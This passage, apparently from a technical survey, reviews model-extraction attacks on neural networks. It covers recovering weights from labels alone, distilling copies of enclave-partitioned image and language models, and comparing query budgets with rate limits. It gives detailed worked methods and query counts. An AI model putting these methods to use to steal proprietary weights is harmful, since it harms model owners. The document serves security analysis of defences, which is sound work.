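| CIFAR-100 | 36.3% / 58.5% | 42.4% / 65.3% | 36.4% / 65.3% | 36.9% / 69.5% |
| GTSRB | 7.2% / 50.2% | 6.9% / 52.0% | 7.2% / 51.7% | 7.0% / 59.4% |
| SVHN | 5.8% / 9.2% | 9.3% / 21.0% | 5.8% / 18.4% | 5.6% / 20.6% |

On CIFAR-10, DivQAT increased the target's error by 4.5 points and the copy's by only 3.1, although Khaled and colleagues say it does not compromise accuracy. The largest loss they report is smaller, at 3.66 points, because they compare DivQAT with the unrounded network, which was less accurate than the one from ordinary quantized training. On both CIFAR datasets, Deception increased the copy's error by about as much as DivQAT or slightly more, and barely affected the target's accuracy. The combination looks more promising because it increased the copy's error by between 6 and 11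 points on each dataset and never increased the target's by more than 0.8.

DivQAT was far more effective against two attacks that generate their own images and use the target's responses to improve those images. On SVHN, it raised the error of one attack's copy from 6.6% to 84.1%. But these attacks needed 20 million queries, and an attacker with suitable ordinary images would have little reason to use them.

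Quantization alone gave little protection in most of these tests. Rounding the finished CIFAR-10 network without retraining raised its error from 16.4% to 16.7% and the error of the KnockoffNets copy from 20.6% to 21.2%. On GTSRB, the same step raised the copy's error from 43.9% to 50.2% and barely affected the target's error.

None of the attacks was designed with DivQAT in mind. The method that defeated prediction poisoning could not be applied directly, because a DivQAT network has no hidden clean scores to restore. An attacker could ignore the probabilities and train on the labels, which have to stay mostly correct for customers. Khaled and colleagues acknowledge that their defence might not work against such an attack, and did not test one.

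## Recovering weights from labels alone

An attacker who distrusts a model's scores can use only its labels, and an enclave can force this by withholding the scores. Withholding them stops the attacks on small ReLU networks described earlier, because two nearby inputs almost always get the same label and the attacker measures no change between them.

Cryptanalysts therefore expected label-only responses to prevent exact extraction. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) cite four earlier groups who took this view, including Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov in 2020. They then recovered the weights of small ReLU networks from labels alone, in attacks that took no more than several hours on a single processor core. Their largest targets had about 100,000 parameters, but no target had more than four hidden neurons. In one network, the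 connections from 25,120 inputs to four neurons made up nearly all of the 100,489 parameters.

### The border between two classes

A two-class classifier can compute a single score and return "yes" if it is positive and "no" otherwise. The border between the classes is the set of inputs where the score is zero. Because the score is linear until a neuron switches, the border is made of flat pieces and usually bends where a neuron switches.

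Suppose a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons computes the score max(0, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 3) + max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) − 3. Its border has three straight pieces.

| Neurons that are on | Border | Where the piece ends |
|---|---|---|
| First only | *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 6 | (2, 2) |
| Both | 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 6 | (2, 2) and (3, 0) |
| Second only | *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 3 | (3, 0) |

The attacker starts with two inputs that get different labels, such as (0, 0), labeled "no", and (0, 4), labeled "yes". The midpoint (0, 2) gets the label "no", so the border lies between (0, 2) and (0, 4). Each further query halves the interval, and 49 queries locate the border point (0, 3) to within 10⁻¹⁴.

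A second search finds the border point (−2, 4). Moving from (0, 3) to (−2, 4) leaves *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ unchanged, so the first neuron's weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. The points (2, −1) and (1, −2), on the piece where only the second neuron is on, give the ratio 1 to −1. The middle piece has the ratio 2 to 1, which is the sum of (1, 2) and (1, −1), so both neurons count equally in the score.

The attacker can work out each neuron's bias from the bend where it switches. The second neuron switches at (2, 2), so its bias is 0, and the first switches at (3, 0), so its bias is −3. At (0, 3) the first neuron outputs 3 and the score is zero, so the final bias is also −3. The attacker now has the whole network except for the overall scale of the score, which doesn't affect the labels.

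### Guessing which neurons are on

The example assumed that the attacker knew which neurons were on along each piece, but the labels don't reveal this. Chen and colleagues therefore used brute force. They collected many border points and measured the border's direction at each. They tried different ways of assigning the points to neurons and built a candidate network from each assignment. They discarded candidates that contradicted the measurements and, from the rest, kept the one that best predicted the target's labels.

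They estimate that the computation grows in proportion to *n* × 2^(*n*² + *n* + *k*) for *n* neurons in *k* hidden layers. This is about eight million for four neurons in one layer and more than 10³⁴ for ten. They also estimate that the number of queries doubles with each added neuron, although later authors have described the number of queries as polynomial.

The attack also worked on trained networks with two hidden neurons. Five of these networks distinguished pairs of handwritten digits, such as 0 and 1, and attacking each one took about 1.3 million queries. The largest error in any parameter ranged from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴. For a network with 2,048 inputs and four hidden neurons, locating the border 100 times more precisely took only 14% more queries and made the largest error about 160 times smaller.

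### Recovering one neuron at a time

At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a method that avoids the guessing and also works with more than two classes (*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*). It uses what they call dual points, the places where the border bends.

With numerical outputs, the attacker can recover a neuron's weights up to scale and sign from a single switching point. A bend in the border gives less information, because the attacker can measure only the direction, not the true length, of the vector perpendicular to the border on each side. The neuron's weights must be some combination of these two vectors, but a single bend doesn't show which combination.

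A second bend from the same neuron determines the ratio of its weights. Suppose a network has three inputs and the vectors perpendicular to the border on either side of one bend are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Every combination of these has equal second and third entries. At another bend the vectors are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2), and every combination of these has a first entry of zero. The neuron's weights must meet both conditions, so they are a multiple of (0, 1, 1).

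The attacker must also work out which bends come from the same neuron. In a network with many inputs, the combinations from two unrelated bends almost never match, so the attacker can compare bends in pairs and group those whose combinations do. The attacker works layer by layer, as with numerical outputs, and needs more bends for deeper layers because neurons that output zero hide some of the weights.

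To find a neuron's sign, the attacker starts at a bend the neuron causes in the border and walks along the border in both directions. On the side where the neuron is on, its output changes too, so the inputs to later layers tend to change faster and a later neuron tends to switch sooner. The shorter walk is therefore probably on that side. A single comparison of the two walks is often wrong, so the attacker again takes a majority vote. If 55% of the comparisons are right, about 1,000 votes give 99% confidence, and if 65% are right, about 100 are enough.

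Carlini and colleagues tested these steps on a classifier for CIFAR-10 images. The classifier had 935,370 parameters, with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. It was right 52% of the time, which is typical for such a simple design. They recovered the weights up to scale and sign in about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with a GPU, and all the signs in another 8.5 hours.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method's parts but did not carry out a complete theft. They calculated the border's directions from the network's internal values instead of measuring them with queries, and they did not count the time needed to group the bends by neuron. For each layer, they assumed they had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly.

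### Neurons that almost never switch

The claim that the attack runs in polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. For this to hold, the attacker must find bends from every neuron without an enormous number of queries. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their attack can miss a neuron that does not affect the border, but they considered this unlikely in a normally trained network.

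Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) disputed this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer to recognise digits and items of clothing. In each layer, they looked for the neuron least likely to be off and the neuron least likely to be on for random inputs. Both probabilities fell roughly exponentially with depth.

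They also found that the share of bends belonging to a neuron is roughly proportional to 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the neuron is on. The expression equals 0.5 for a neuron that is on half the time and about 0.000002 for one that is off for one in a million inputs. The attacker would therefore find bends from the second neuron about 250,000 times less often.

The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, but leaving out one that is always on distorts the weights recovered in the next layer, because that neuron contributes to every output. Ito and colleagues left one such neuron out of the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Collecting more bends reduced the error at first, but then the improvement levelled off. Their analysis shows that some error should remain even if the attacker's calculations are perfectly precise. The error was smaller in wider networks,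 where a single neuron matters less.

Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, recovers the always-on neurons from bends in the next layer. It can work because ReLU has no effect on a neuron that never switches off. Suppose such a neuron outputs *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 10, and two neurons in the next layer multiply this by 3 and −1. The sums in those two neurons then include 3*x*₁ + 6*x*₂ and −*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, respectively. The attacker can measure these extra terms where the two neurons switch, and the coefficients in both have the same 1-to-2 ratio as in the always-on neuron.

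The resulting network may not have the original weights, but it gives the same outputs as long as the always-on neurons stay on. So the two groups disagree partly about what the attack has to achieve. If no input ever switches a neuron off, queries can't reveal its exact switching point, but an attacker who only wants the same behaviour doesn't need it. The polynomial-time claim looks reasonable for networks with four hidden layers, which Carlini and colleagues tested, but too strong for one with 20. Both groups assume that the target computes very precisely, so the theory does not cover the low-precision arithmetic common in deployed networks.

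### Extraction from start to finish

Finding signs by walking along the border takes many queries if the attacker sees only labels. With 3,072 inputs, measuring the border's direction once takes about 3,000 searches of roughly 50 queries each, or about 150,000 queries. The attacker may have to measure it again each time the border turns during a walk.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) find the signs without extra queries by reusing the directions already measured on the two sides of each bend. On the side where a neuron is on, its weights help determine the border's direction, so the angle between the weights and that direction varies more from bend to bend. The neuron contributes nothing on the other side, so the side with more variation is probably the one where the neuron is on. In deeper layers, they also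 have to correct for how earlier layers stretch and squeeze the input.

With 50 bends per neuron, they correctly identified 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers of a trained network with 128 neurons per layer. *Normal Alignment* (2026) describes another method that infers the signs from the border's directions, and reports recovering every sign in polynomial time.

Ito and colleagues then carried out a complete attack using only labels. Their target networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and were trained on the digit and clothing images. The attack sometimes produced false neurons, for example by mistaking a stretch of the border for a place where a neuron switches. Ito and colleagues rejected some of these by checking whether the border bent where it should if the neuron were real, and they used cross-layer extraction to fill in missing weights.

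The attack recovered every neuron except those that were always or almost always off. On 100,000 random-noise inputs, each copy gave the same label as its target more than 98% of the time, though agreement on real images could be higher or lower. Ito and colleagues believe this was the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks of this kind. An updated version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had included a complete attack, but on an artificial network that had not been trained.

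### Faster grouping and convolutional networks

Grouping the bends by neuron had been the other major obstacle. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the work this takes. One of its tests uses only the four perpendicular vectors from a pair of bends, two from each, whereas the original method had to analyse about twice as many vectors as the layer has inputs. The four vectors are normally independent if the bends come from different neurons, but at most three are independent if the bends come from the same neuron, because that neuron's weights are a combination of either bend's two vectors.

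Their other test estimates a neuron's weights from each bend separately and checks whether the estimates point along the same line. With it, they grouped 2,000 bends in about a minute, compared with about 847 hours for the original method.

Using only labels, the attack took a little over four hours to recover the first two layers' weights, up to sign, from a trained network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons. It then recovered 26 of the 64 neurons in the third layer, where the experiment was stopped to keep the comparison with the older method practical.

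They also attacked a network the same size as the CIFAR-10 target, again using internal values to find the bends. Recovering the first layer took 6.4 hours. They estimated that the original grouping method would have taken about 94 years on 100,000 bends, whereas Carlini and colleagues had expected it to take weeks on a larger number of bends. The estimate extrapolates from a small sample, and running the comparisons in parallel would shorten the time considerably.

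Max pooling complicates recovery in convolutional networks. It keeps only the largest number in each small window, so the border can bend when a different number becomes the largest, even if no neuron switches. However, a convolutional layer reuses a small set of weights, called a kernel, across the image, so bends from different positions give information about the same weights. Chen and colleagues grouped bends by kernel instead of by neuron and recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image network, in 12.7 hours. These layers have 2,572 parameters, about 4% of the total in the standard version of LeNet-5.

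The table compares the main experiments. The first two studies used 64-bit arithmetic, and the algebraic attack also requires high precision to achieve its tiny errors. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Attack | Target | Parameters attacked | Queries | Time | Largest weight error | What the researchers ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | 25,120 inputs, 4 hidden neurons, random weights | 100,489 | 107 million | Several hours, one core | 10⁻⁷ | Complete attack from labels |
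| Carlini and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10 network, 832 hidden neurons | 935,370 | – | About 25 hours, 256 cores | Usually below 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Parts of the attack, with internal values |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | First two layers of a 64-neuron-wide network | 8,320 | 1.8 billion | 4.3 hours | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | Weights up to sign, from labels |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2,572 | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours | 10⁻¹¹ | Both layers, from labels |
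| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | About 14,000 with full-size images | – | – | Over 98% of labels agree | Complete attack from labels |

Every polynomial-time claim in the table is a theoretical result. The experiments show that the steps work at the sizes tested, but not how running time grows for much larger networks.

### Attacks without a known architecture

All the attacks in the table assume that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how wide they are. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) remove this assumption for convolutional layers in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. They noticed that the weight vectors recovered at bends already reveal the layout.

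If a vector has nonzero entries only in a five-by-five patch of the image, the layer is convolutional and its kernel is five by five. The distance between neighbouring patches gives the kernel's stride, and the number of different kernels gives the number of output channels. Max pooling produces vectors that are the difference between two shifted copies of a kernel. Liu and colleagues exactly recovered the architecture of every network they tested, from either labels or numerical outputs, with few additional queries.

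For fully connected networks, the evidence from labels is weaker. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered unknown depths and widths, but they used numerical outputs. They report that Carlini and colleagues have suggested recovering the architecture from labels by counting the groups of bends in each layer and checking whether any bends remain unexplained. Hiding the architecture therefore looks like weak protection, at least for small networks.

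### What labels deny the attacker

A label from a two-class model contains at most one bit of information. A label from a ten-class model contains at most 3.3 bits, while its ten scores in 64-bit arithmetic take up 640 bits. The 100,489 parameters in the table's first row take up 6.4 million bits at that precision, so an attacker would need at least 6.4 million one-bit answers to recover arbitrary values exactly. The actual attack used about 17 times that many answers.

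The two attacks on LeNet-5 with max pooling are more directly comparable. Recovering its convolutional layers took 164 million queries with numerical outputs and 2.1 billion with labels, about 13 times as many. Labels also don't reveal the scores. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves every label unchanged, so a copy that always gives the right label may still give the wrong confidence.

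None of these experiments used an enclave. Their setup most closely matches an enclave that shields the whole network and returns only a label. If the enclave shields only the last few layers, the attacker already has the earlier ones and can start with the first shielded layer. The network left to recover is shallower, so neurons that never switch should be less of a problem. If the enclave accepts any activation as input, the attacker might also be able to switch neurons that no genuine input would switch.

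An enclave can make the search for the border much harder by accepting only coarse inputs. If each pixel has 256 possible values, changing one pixel locates the border to within about 0.4% of the pixel's range, whereas Chen and colleagues searched to 10⁻¹² or finer in 2024. Low-precision arithmetic inside the enclave would also blur the bends. Either measure could defeat the attack, but these studies tested neither.

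The attacks also depend on the sharp bends that ReLU and max pooling create in the border between labels. Smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU make that border curve gradually. None of these label-only attacks has recovered a transformer, and the largest trained networks in the table that were fully recovered from labels had fewer than 100 hidden neurons.

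## Copying a shielded model from its labels

Cryptanalysis has recovered weights from labels, but only for small networks. An attacker who wants a working copy of a larger network can use distillation instead.

### Building the substitute

Zhang and colleagues attacked partitioned image classifiers in three steps. They first worked out the architecture from the exposed layers and the outputs, and downloaded a public model with the same or an equivalent design. They then replaced its weights with the private ones wherever those were visible, so public weights remained only where the private ones were hidden. Finally, they submitted images to the protected network and trained the whole substitute on the labels it returned.

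The tests covered three networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 (photographs in ten categories) and UTKFace (photographs of faces in four racial groups). The attacker saw only labels, and the number of queries was limited to 1% of the number of training examples. This allowed fewer than 500 labels for either CIFAR dataset, or fewer than five per category for CIFAR-100. In their extended study, Li and colleagues added ResNet34 and VGG19, which raised the number of network and dataset combinations from 12 to 20.

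Both studies divide each copy's accuracy by that of a copy made with the whole network shielded. With full shielding, the attacker also starts from a public model but has no private weights to put in it. The table gives the average ratios and the copy's accuracy in one of the tests.

| Scheme | Inside the enclave | Ratio, 12 combinations | Ratio, 20 combinations | Copy of ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
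| No protection | Nothing | 4.26 | 4.57 | 95.9% |
| ShadowNet | ReLUs, with disguised weights outside | 4.28 | 4.56 | 91.6% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 | 4.10 | 93.9% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 | 4.27 | 87.6% |
| Magnitude | ReLUs and the largest 1% of the weights | 3.91 | 3.85 | 89.9% |
| Soter | A random 20% of the layers | 3.76 | 4.20 | 92.6% |
| Full shielding | Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 19.9% |

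The figure of 4.26 for an unprotected network comes from the main text of the first study, which also reports it as 4.24 and 4.28 elsewhere. Whichever value is used, all five partitions left the attacker nearly as well off as having no protection.

The ranking of the schemes means little because it changes with the combinations tested. Soter ranked first over 12 combinations but third over 20. Magnitude held the copy to 14.3% on ResNet34 with CIFAR-10, but the copy scored 82.7% on VGG19 with the same dataset. As with ShadowNet, both teams tested their own implementations, but the attack would work in much the same way against a real enclave.

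### Why a few hidden layers add little

The ArrowMatch study found that fine-tuning usually changes a public model's weights only slightly. A public layer is therefore a good substitute for a hidden private one, and a little training on labels corrects much of the mismatch. This works especially well for the first layers of an image network, which respond to edges and other simple patterns that are useful for almost any task. Hiding the first four layers of ResNet18 reduced the attacker's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only two percentage points.

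The last layer is harder to replace. The public model's version sorts images into different categories, so the attacker has to train a new one. This layer is small. In ResNet18, it turns 512 numbers into ten scores using 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million weights and biases. The exposed layers already produce the right 512 numbers, so the attacker can train the last layer fairly well with a few hundred labels. With the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, the layer has 51,300 weights and biases, and the copy's accuracy fell to 70.1%, compared with 81.6% for the unprotected network.

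A stronger attacker would also use the exposed activations. Li and colleagues point out that someone who sees the inputs and outputs of a shielded segment can train a substitute for that segment alone. With Serdab, the attacker sees the complete output of the fourth layer for every image, which is far more information than a label. With DarkneTZ, the shielded layer is a linear classifier with visible inputs, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed only 900 labels to copy a small classifier of that kind.

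Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of each network the enclave would have to compute before the copies became no better than label-only ones. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the share was 82% when they shielded layers from the last one backwards, 91% when they chose the largest weights, and 95% when they shielded layers from the first one forwards or chose them at random. If an enclave is 30 times slower than a GPU, computing 82% of the network inside it makes the whole network about 25 times slower, which saves little time compared with shielding everything.

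The share of the computation that had to be shielded was also hard to predict. For AlexNet, shielding the last 39% was enough on STL10 and UTKFace, but both CIFAR datasets required shielding all of it. The owner would have to run the attack on every new model to find the necessary share.

### Training the private part separately

Zhang and colleagues blame the practice of training a network on private data before splitting it, because the training changes the exposed layers as well as the hidden ones. An earlier system, eNNclave, avoided this by leaving unmodified public layers outside the enclave and training only the last layer on private data. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, eNNclave lowered accuracy by 34% on average.

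Their own design, TEESlice, also keeps the public layers unchanged but adds small private layers, called slices, alongside them. Each slice takes the output of one public layer, feeds another at most two layers later, and is 18 times smaller than the public layer it runs beside. Training adjusts the slices and a multiplier for each slice's output. The owner then removes the slices with the smallest multipliers, retrains the rest and repeats this as long as the network keeps 99% of the original's accuracy.

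When the network runs, the enclave computes the slices and the nonlinear steps, and the GPU computes the public linear layers. Anyone can download the weights on the GPU, so an attacker learns nothing new from reading them. The enclave masks every activation it sends out, using a new mask each time, to prevent an attacker from recovering the slices by regression.

TEESlice can check the GPU's work with Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the activation is (4, 3) and the weight matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 5), so the correct output is (11, 19). The enclave has already chosen the secret numbers (3, 2) and multiplied the matrix by them, which gives (8, 13). It computes 4×8 + 3×13 = 71 from the activation and 3×11 + 2×19 = 71 from the output. If the GPU had returned (12, 19), the second result would have been 74. The check takes far less computation than the multiplication. Because the enclave checks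 the genuine result, an attacker can't defeat the check by learning to recognise test inputs, as it can with Soter.

### What TEESlice costs and how well it resists

On average, the slices accounted for 5% of the network's computation across the 12 combinations and 3.4% across the 20. Zhang and colleagues timed the design on a desktop computer with a real SGX enclave and an older consumer GPU. It processed 41 to 86 images a second, on average 18 times as many as with full shielding. With ResNet18, it processed 47 to 65 images a second, depending on the dataset, compared with 8 when the model was fully shielded and 289 when it was unprotected. Moving data between the enclave and the GPU took 36% of the time, and computation on the GPU took 3%.

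Zhang and colleagues report an average relative accuracy loss of 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which became more accurate because TEESlice replaced it with a larger public network. Losses were larger on CIFAR-100, where ResNet18 fell from 79.9% to 76.8% and ResNet34 from 81.0% to 76.5%. Both results are well below the 99% threshold that the pruning procedure is supposed to enforce.

Copies of networks protected by TEESlice were 1.23 times as accurate as label-only copies over 12 combinations and 1.32 times as accurate over 20. They were more accurate in 15 of the 20. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the copy scored 31.4%, compared with 19.9% under full shielding.

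This may not be a leak. The attackers in the two settings trained networks with different architectures, and the results varied a good deal for no obvious reason. Two attackers who should both have been training a ResNet18 on labels from the same protected network reached 25.6% and 17.3%. Zhang and colleagues also gave attackers between 50 and 30,000 labels and found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding. This does not prove the two are equally safe, but it makes a large difference unlikely.

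The supply of masks is a more serious concern. Reviewers of the original paper asked whether a heavily used device would run out of masks, and whether replacing them would add overhead that the paper had not measured. Zhang and colleagues replied that the model's owner could send a new batch whenever fewer than 5% were left. This resembles the trusted-server remedy that Saini and colleagues suggested for TransLinkGuard and has the same drawbacks.

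### Slices for language models

Li and colleagues extended TEESlice to language models by making the slices with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. LoRA leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and trains two narrow matrices beside it. For a square layer of width 4,096 and a narrow width of 8, the two matrices contain 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as the layer. The owner keeps the slices with the largest weights and removes the others.

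Attention causes a difficulty that image networks do not have, because it multiplies activations by other activations. Suppose the enclave uses the GPU to multiply 4 by 3 and masks the numbers by adding 10 and 20. The GPU computes 14 × 23 = 322. To recover 12, the enclave must subtract 10 × 20 = 200, 4 × 20 = 80 and 10 × 3 = 30. It can compute the 200 in advance, but the other two products involve the live activations and take as much work as the original multiplication.

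Li and colleagues therefore replace some attention steps with a simpler kind that multiplies activations only by fixed weights. The simpler kind is less accurate, so the model uses a mixture of both during training, with a penalty that pushes it towards the simpler one. The owner then replaces ordinary attention only in the layers where the trained model relies little on it. Li and colleagues report that language models protected this way are as hard to copy as fully shielded ones.

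### More labels make better copies

The ratios of around four depend on how few labels the attacker could collect. In *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026), the attacker collected 50,000. The targets were small image classifiers with 8-bit weights and activations, of the kind used on microcontrollers in doorbells and sensors. The attacker could only submit images and read labels, so the setting resembles a fully shielded network, although it had no enclave. A second microcontroller fed in the images in place of the camera and read each label from an output pin. On the fastest of three boards, collecting all the labels took half an hour.

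The attacker then trained two public models, a ResNet-50 and a MobileNet, on the labels. On CIFAR-10, the copies gave the same answer as the target for 82.7% and 83.8% of test images. Zhang and colleagues' label-only copy of ResNet18 agreed with its target on only 20.2% of images from the same dataset. The targets differ, but the most likely explanation is that Huckelberry and colleagues had at least 100 times as many labels. They also used the target's own training images, which an attacker may not have.

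Full shielding therefore looks much weaker against a patient attacker. In the ResNet18 test on CIFAR-10, the unprotected network was 4.8 times as accurate as the label-only copy. If that copy had reached 83% accuracy, as Huckelberry and colleagues' did, the ratio would have been less than 1.2. A partition that exposes most of the weights would then have done the owner much less additional harm, because an attacker could have copied most of the network's accuracy even under full shielding.

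Quantization did not protect the targets. Copies of the full-precision versions of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 83.0% and 83.4% agreement, almost the same as copies of the 8-bit versions. On a second task, deciding whether a photograph shows a person, the copies reached 79.4% and 82.1% agreement with the 8-bit target but were much less accurate, at 70% and 72% compared with the target's 86%.

### What scores and activations add

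In Tang and colleagues' Caltech256 tests, the best copy was about seven percentage points more accurate when trained on scores than on labels, even with 50,000 queries. Exposed weights can help an attacker more than scores do. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, copies made with fewer than 500 labels agreed with the target on 96.1% of images under Serdab and 89.0% under DarkneTZ. Both figures are higher than Huckelberry and colleagues achieved with 50,000 labels and no private weights, though they attacked a different network.

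An attacker who sees full activations can make the closest copies. Zheng and colleagues reconstructed transformer blocks with random weights, and the output errors stayed below 1%. These errors are not directly comparable with agreement between labels, because a small error in a block may never change the model's final answer.

A copy with 83% agreement can still help an attacker fool the target. Huckelberry and colleagues used theirs to design image changes too slight for people to notice, shifting each pixel by at most 3% of its range. These changes cut the accuracy of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 target from 85.3% to 38.0%. The attacker needed a copy because they could not see how the target's answers depend on each pixel.

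### A distillation that failed

Distillation did badly in one test on language models, reported in *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's defence, TaylorMLP, uses no enclave. The owner lets customers run the model on their own machines but withholds the weights of the second linear layer in each feed-forward part. Customers instead receive the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates the activation function and the layer together as a sum of powers. The series is deliberately slower to compute than the original, to discourage large-scale unauthorised use. Llama-3-8B took 4.3 times as long per token with a series accurate enough to preserve its performance.

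To test the defence, Wang and colleagues replaced the withheld weights, 1.31 billion of the model's eight billion, with random numbers and trained the model to reproduce the original's output probabilities on web text. The resulting model was useless, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 265.62 in the paper's text and 256.62 in its table, compared with 12.72 for the original. When asked to fill in missing words, it repeated a single meaningless term.

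This attacker was weak because it started from random numbers, which are much worse than the weights of a related public model, and had to repair all 32 layers at once using only the model's final output. The customer's own machine also computes everything that enters and leaves each protected layer. In Llama-3-8B, the weights before each protected layer are public, so an attacker can calculate the layer's exact inputs and recover its weights by regression. TaylorMLP withholds the weights for about 10,000 of these inputs, so roughly 10,000 sufficiently varied tokens should be enough to recover them.

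The customer may be able to recover the weights even more easily from the coefficients themselves. According to the published formula, the second coefficient for each weight is the weight multiplied by the slope of the activation function at a fixed point, which the customer receives. For SiLU the slope at zero is 0.5, so a weight of 3 gives a coefficient of 1.5, and dividing by 0.5 returns the weight. Biases would complicate the calculation, but Llama's feed-forward layers have none. Wang and colleagues describe recovering the weights from the coefficients as infeasible, but their experiments tested only retraining.

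More recent attacks on partly exposed language models have used the kinds of information that this attacker ignored. ArrowMatch started from related public models, and Saini and colleagues used the values crossing a simulated boundary.

### Agreement without the same weights

A high rate of agreement does not show that the attacker has recovered the target's weights. In Huckelberry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the MobileNet copy agreed with the target slightly more often than the ResNet-50 copy did. The target was a small ResNet, so the copy that agreed more often had a different kind of architecture.

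Some agreement is also inevitable when both networks are usually right. The MobileNet copy was 84.4% accurate and its target 84.3%. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on about 71% of images. Networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, so two networks trained separately would probably agree more often than that.

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extraction meets Distillation* why perfect label agreement does not determine the weights. Suppose a hidden neuron outputs *h*, and the scores for two classes are 2*h* and 5 − *h*. The first class wins when 3*h* > 5. Adding 100*h* to both scores gives 102*h* and 5 + 99*h*, and the first class still wins in the same cases. Both weights on *h* are now wrong by 100, but no label-only query could reveal the error.

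In their experiments, they combined the two approaches to extraction. They used cryptanalysis to estimate the weights of fully connected networks up to scale and sign, then used labels to choose the signs and train the remaining parameters. In 40 runs on two small artificial networks, the copies matched the target's label on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 new inputs.

Several steps in these attacks used the target's gradients, hidden activations or true weights, so the attacks were incomplete. When Biswas and colleagues stopped using the true weights to find the signs, they got more signs wrong, but the finished copies still agreed closely with their targets because training on the labels compensated for the errors without correcting them.

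A copy can behave differently from its target even when many of its weights are estimated well. On two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the same procedure produced copies that agreed with their targets on only 56.4% and 58.3% of inputs, even with the extra access. The procedure still did better than distillation alone on all three measures Biswas and colleagues used to compare the copies' behaviour.

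## Query limits against the published query counts

An attacker with 50,000 labels can make a much better copy of an image classifier than one with a few hundred, so an owner could try to protect a model by capping queries. A cap works only if the attacker needs far more queries than an honest user and the enclave can keep an accurate count on a device the attacker controls.

### How long the published attacks would take

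The table converts query counts into time under two caps. A cap of 20 queries a second would hardly affect an ordinary user, since the enclave-dependent LLaMA-3 8B that Saini and colleagues tested produced only 18 tokens a second. The other cap, 10,000 queries a day, is much stricter.

| Source | What the attacker obtained | Each response | Queries | At 20 a second | At 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
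| Linear algebra | A linear layer with 4,096 inputs | All outputs | 4,097 | 3.4 minutes | Under a day |
| Saini and colleagues | The secret order of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 numbers | 14,346 | 12 minutes | 1.4 days |
| Huckelberry and colleagues | A copy of a small image classifier | Label | 50,000 | 42 minutes | 5 days |
| Zheng and colleagues | A gated transformer block, 1.05 million random weights | 256 numbers | 268,088 to 333,624 | 3.7 to 4.6 hours | 27 to 33 days |
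| Zheng and colleagues | A ReLU transformer block, 788,224 random parameters | 256 numbers | 368,432 | 5.1 hours | 37 days |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | A ReLU network, 100,480 parameters | 1 number | 3.0 million | 1.7 days | 10 months |
| Noman and colleagues | An 80-40-1 network, about 3,300 parameters | 1 rounded number | 7.7 to 12.2 million | 4.5 to 7.1 days | 2.1 to 3.3 years |
| Shi and Fu | Part of a Qwen layer, 1.6 million weights | 128 numbers | 9.9 million | 5.7 days | 2.7 years |
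| Shi and Fu | A larger part of a Qwen layer, 6.7 million weights | 128 numbers | 28.5 million | 16 days | 7.8 years |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | A network with four hidden neurons, 100,489 parameters | Label | 107 million | 62 days | 29 years |
| Ito and colleagues | Four hidden layers of 16 neurons | Label | 5.3 billion | 8.4 years | 1,450 years |
| Ito and colleagues | Six hidden layers of 16 neurons | Label | 106 billion | 167 years | 29,000 years |

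The range for Noman and colleagues covers only the runs that met their own criterion for success. The failed runs, which had coarser rounding, used up to 47.8 million queries and would have taken 18 to 28 days at 20 queries a second.

Most of the queries needed to recover weights from labels go to finding and measuring bends in the border between classes. Ito and colleagues collected 20,000 bends from each network with four hidden layers and 400,000 from each network with six, which works out to about 265,000 queries per bend in both cases. The rest of the attack took at most about 20 million queries, a tiny share of the total. They suggest future work on collecting bends with fewer queries, so these counts may fall.

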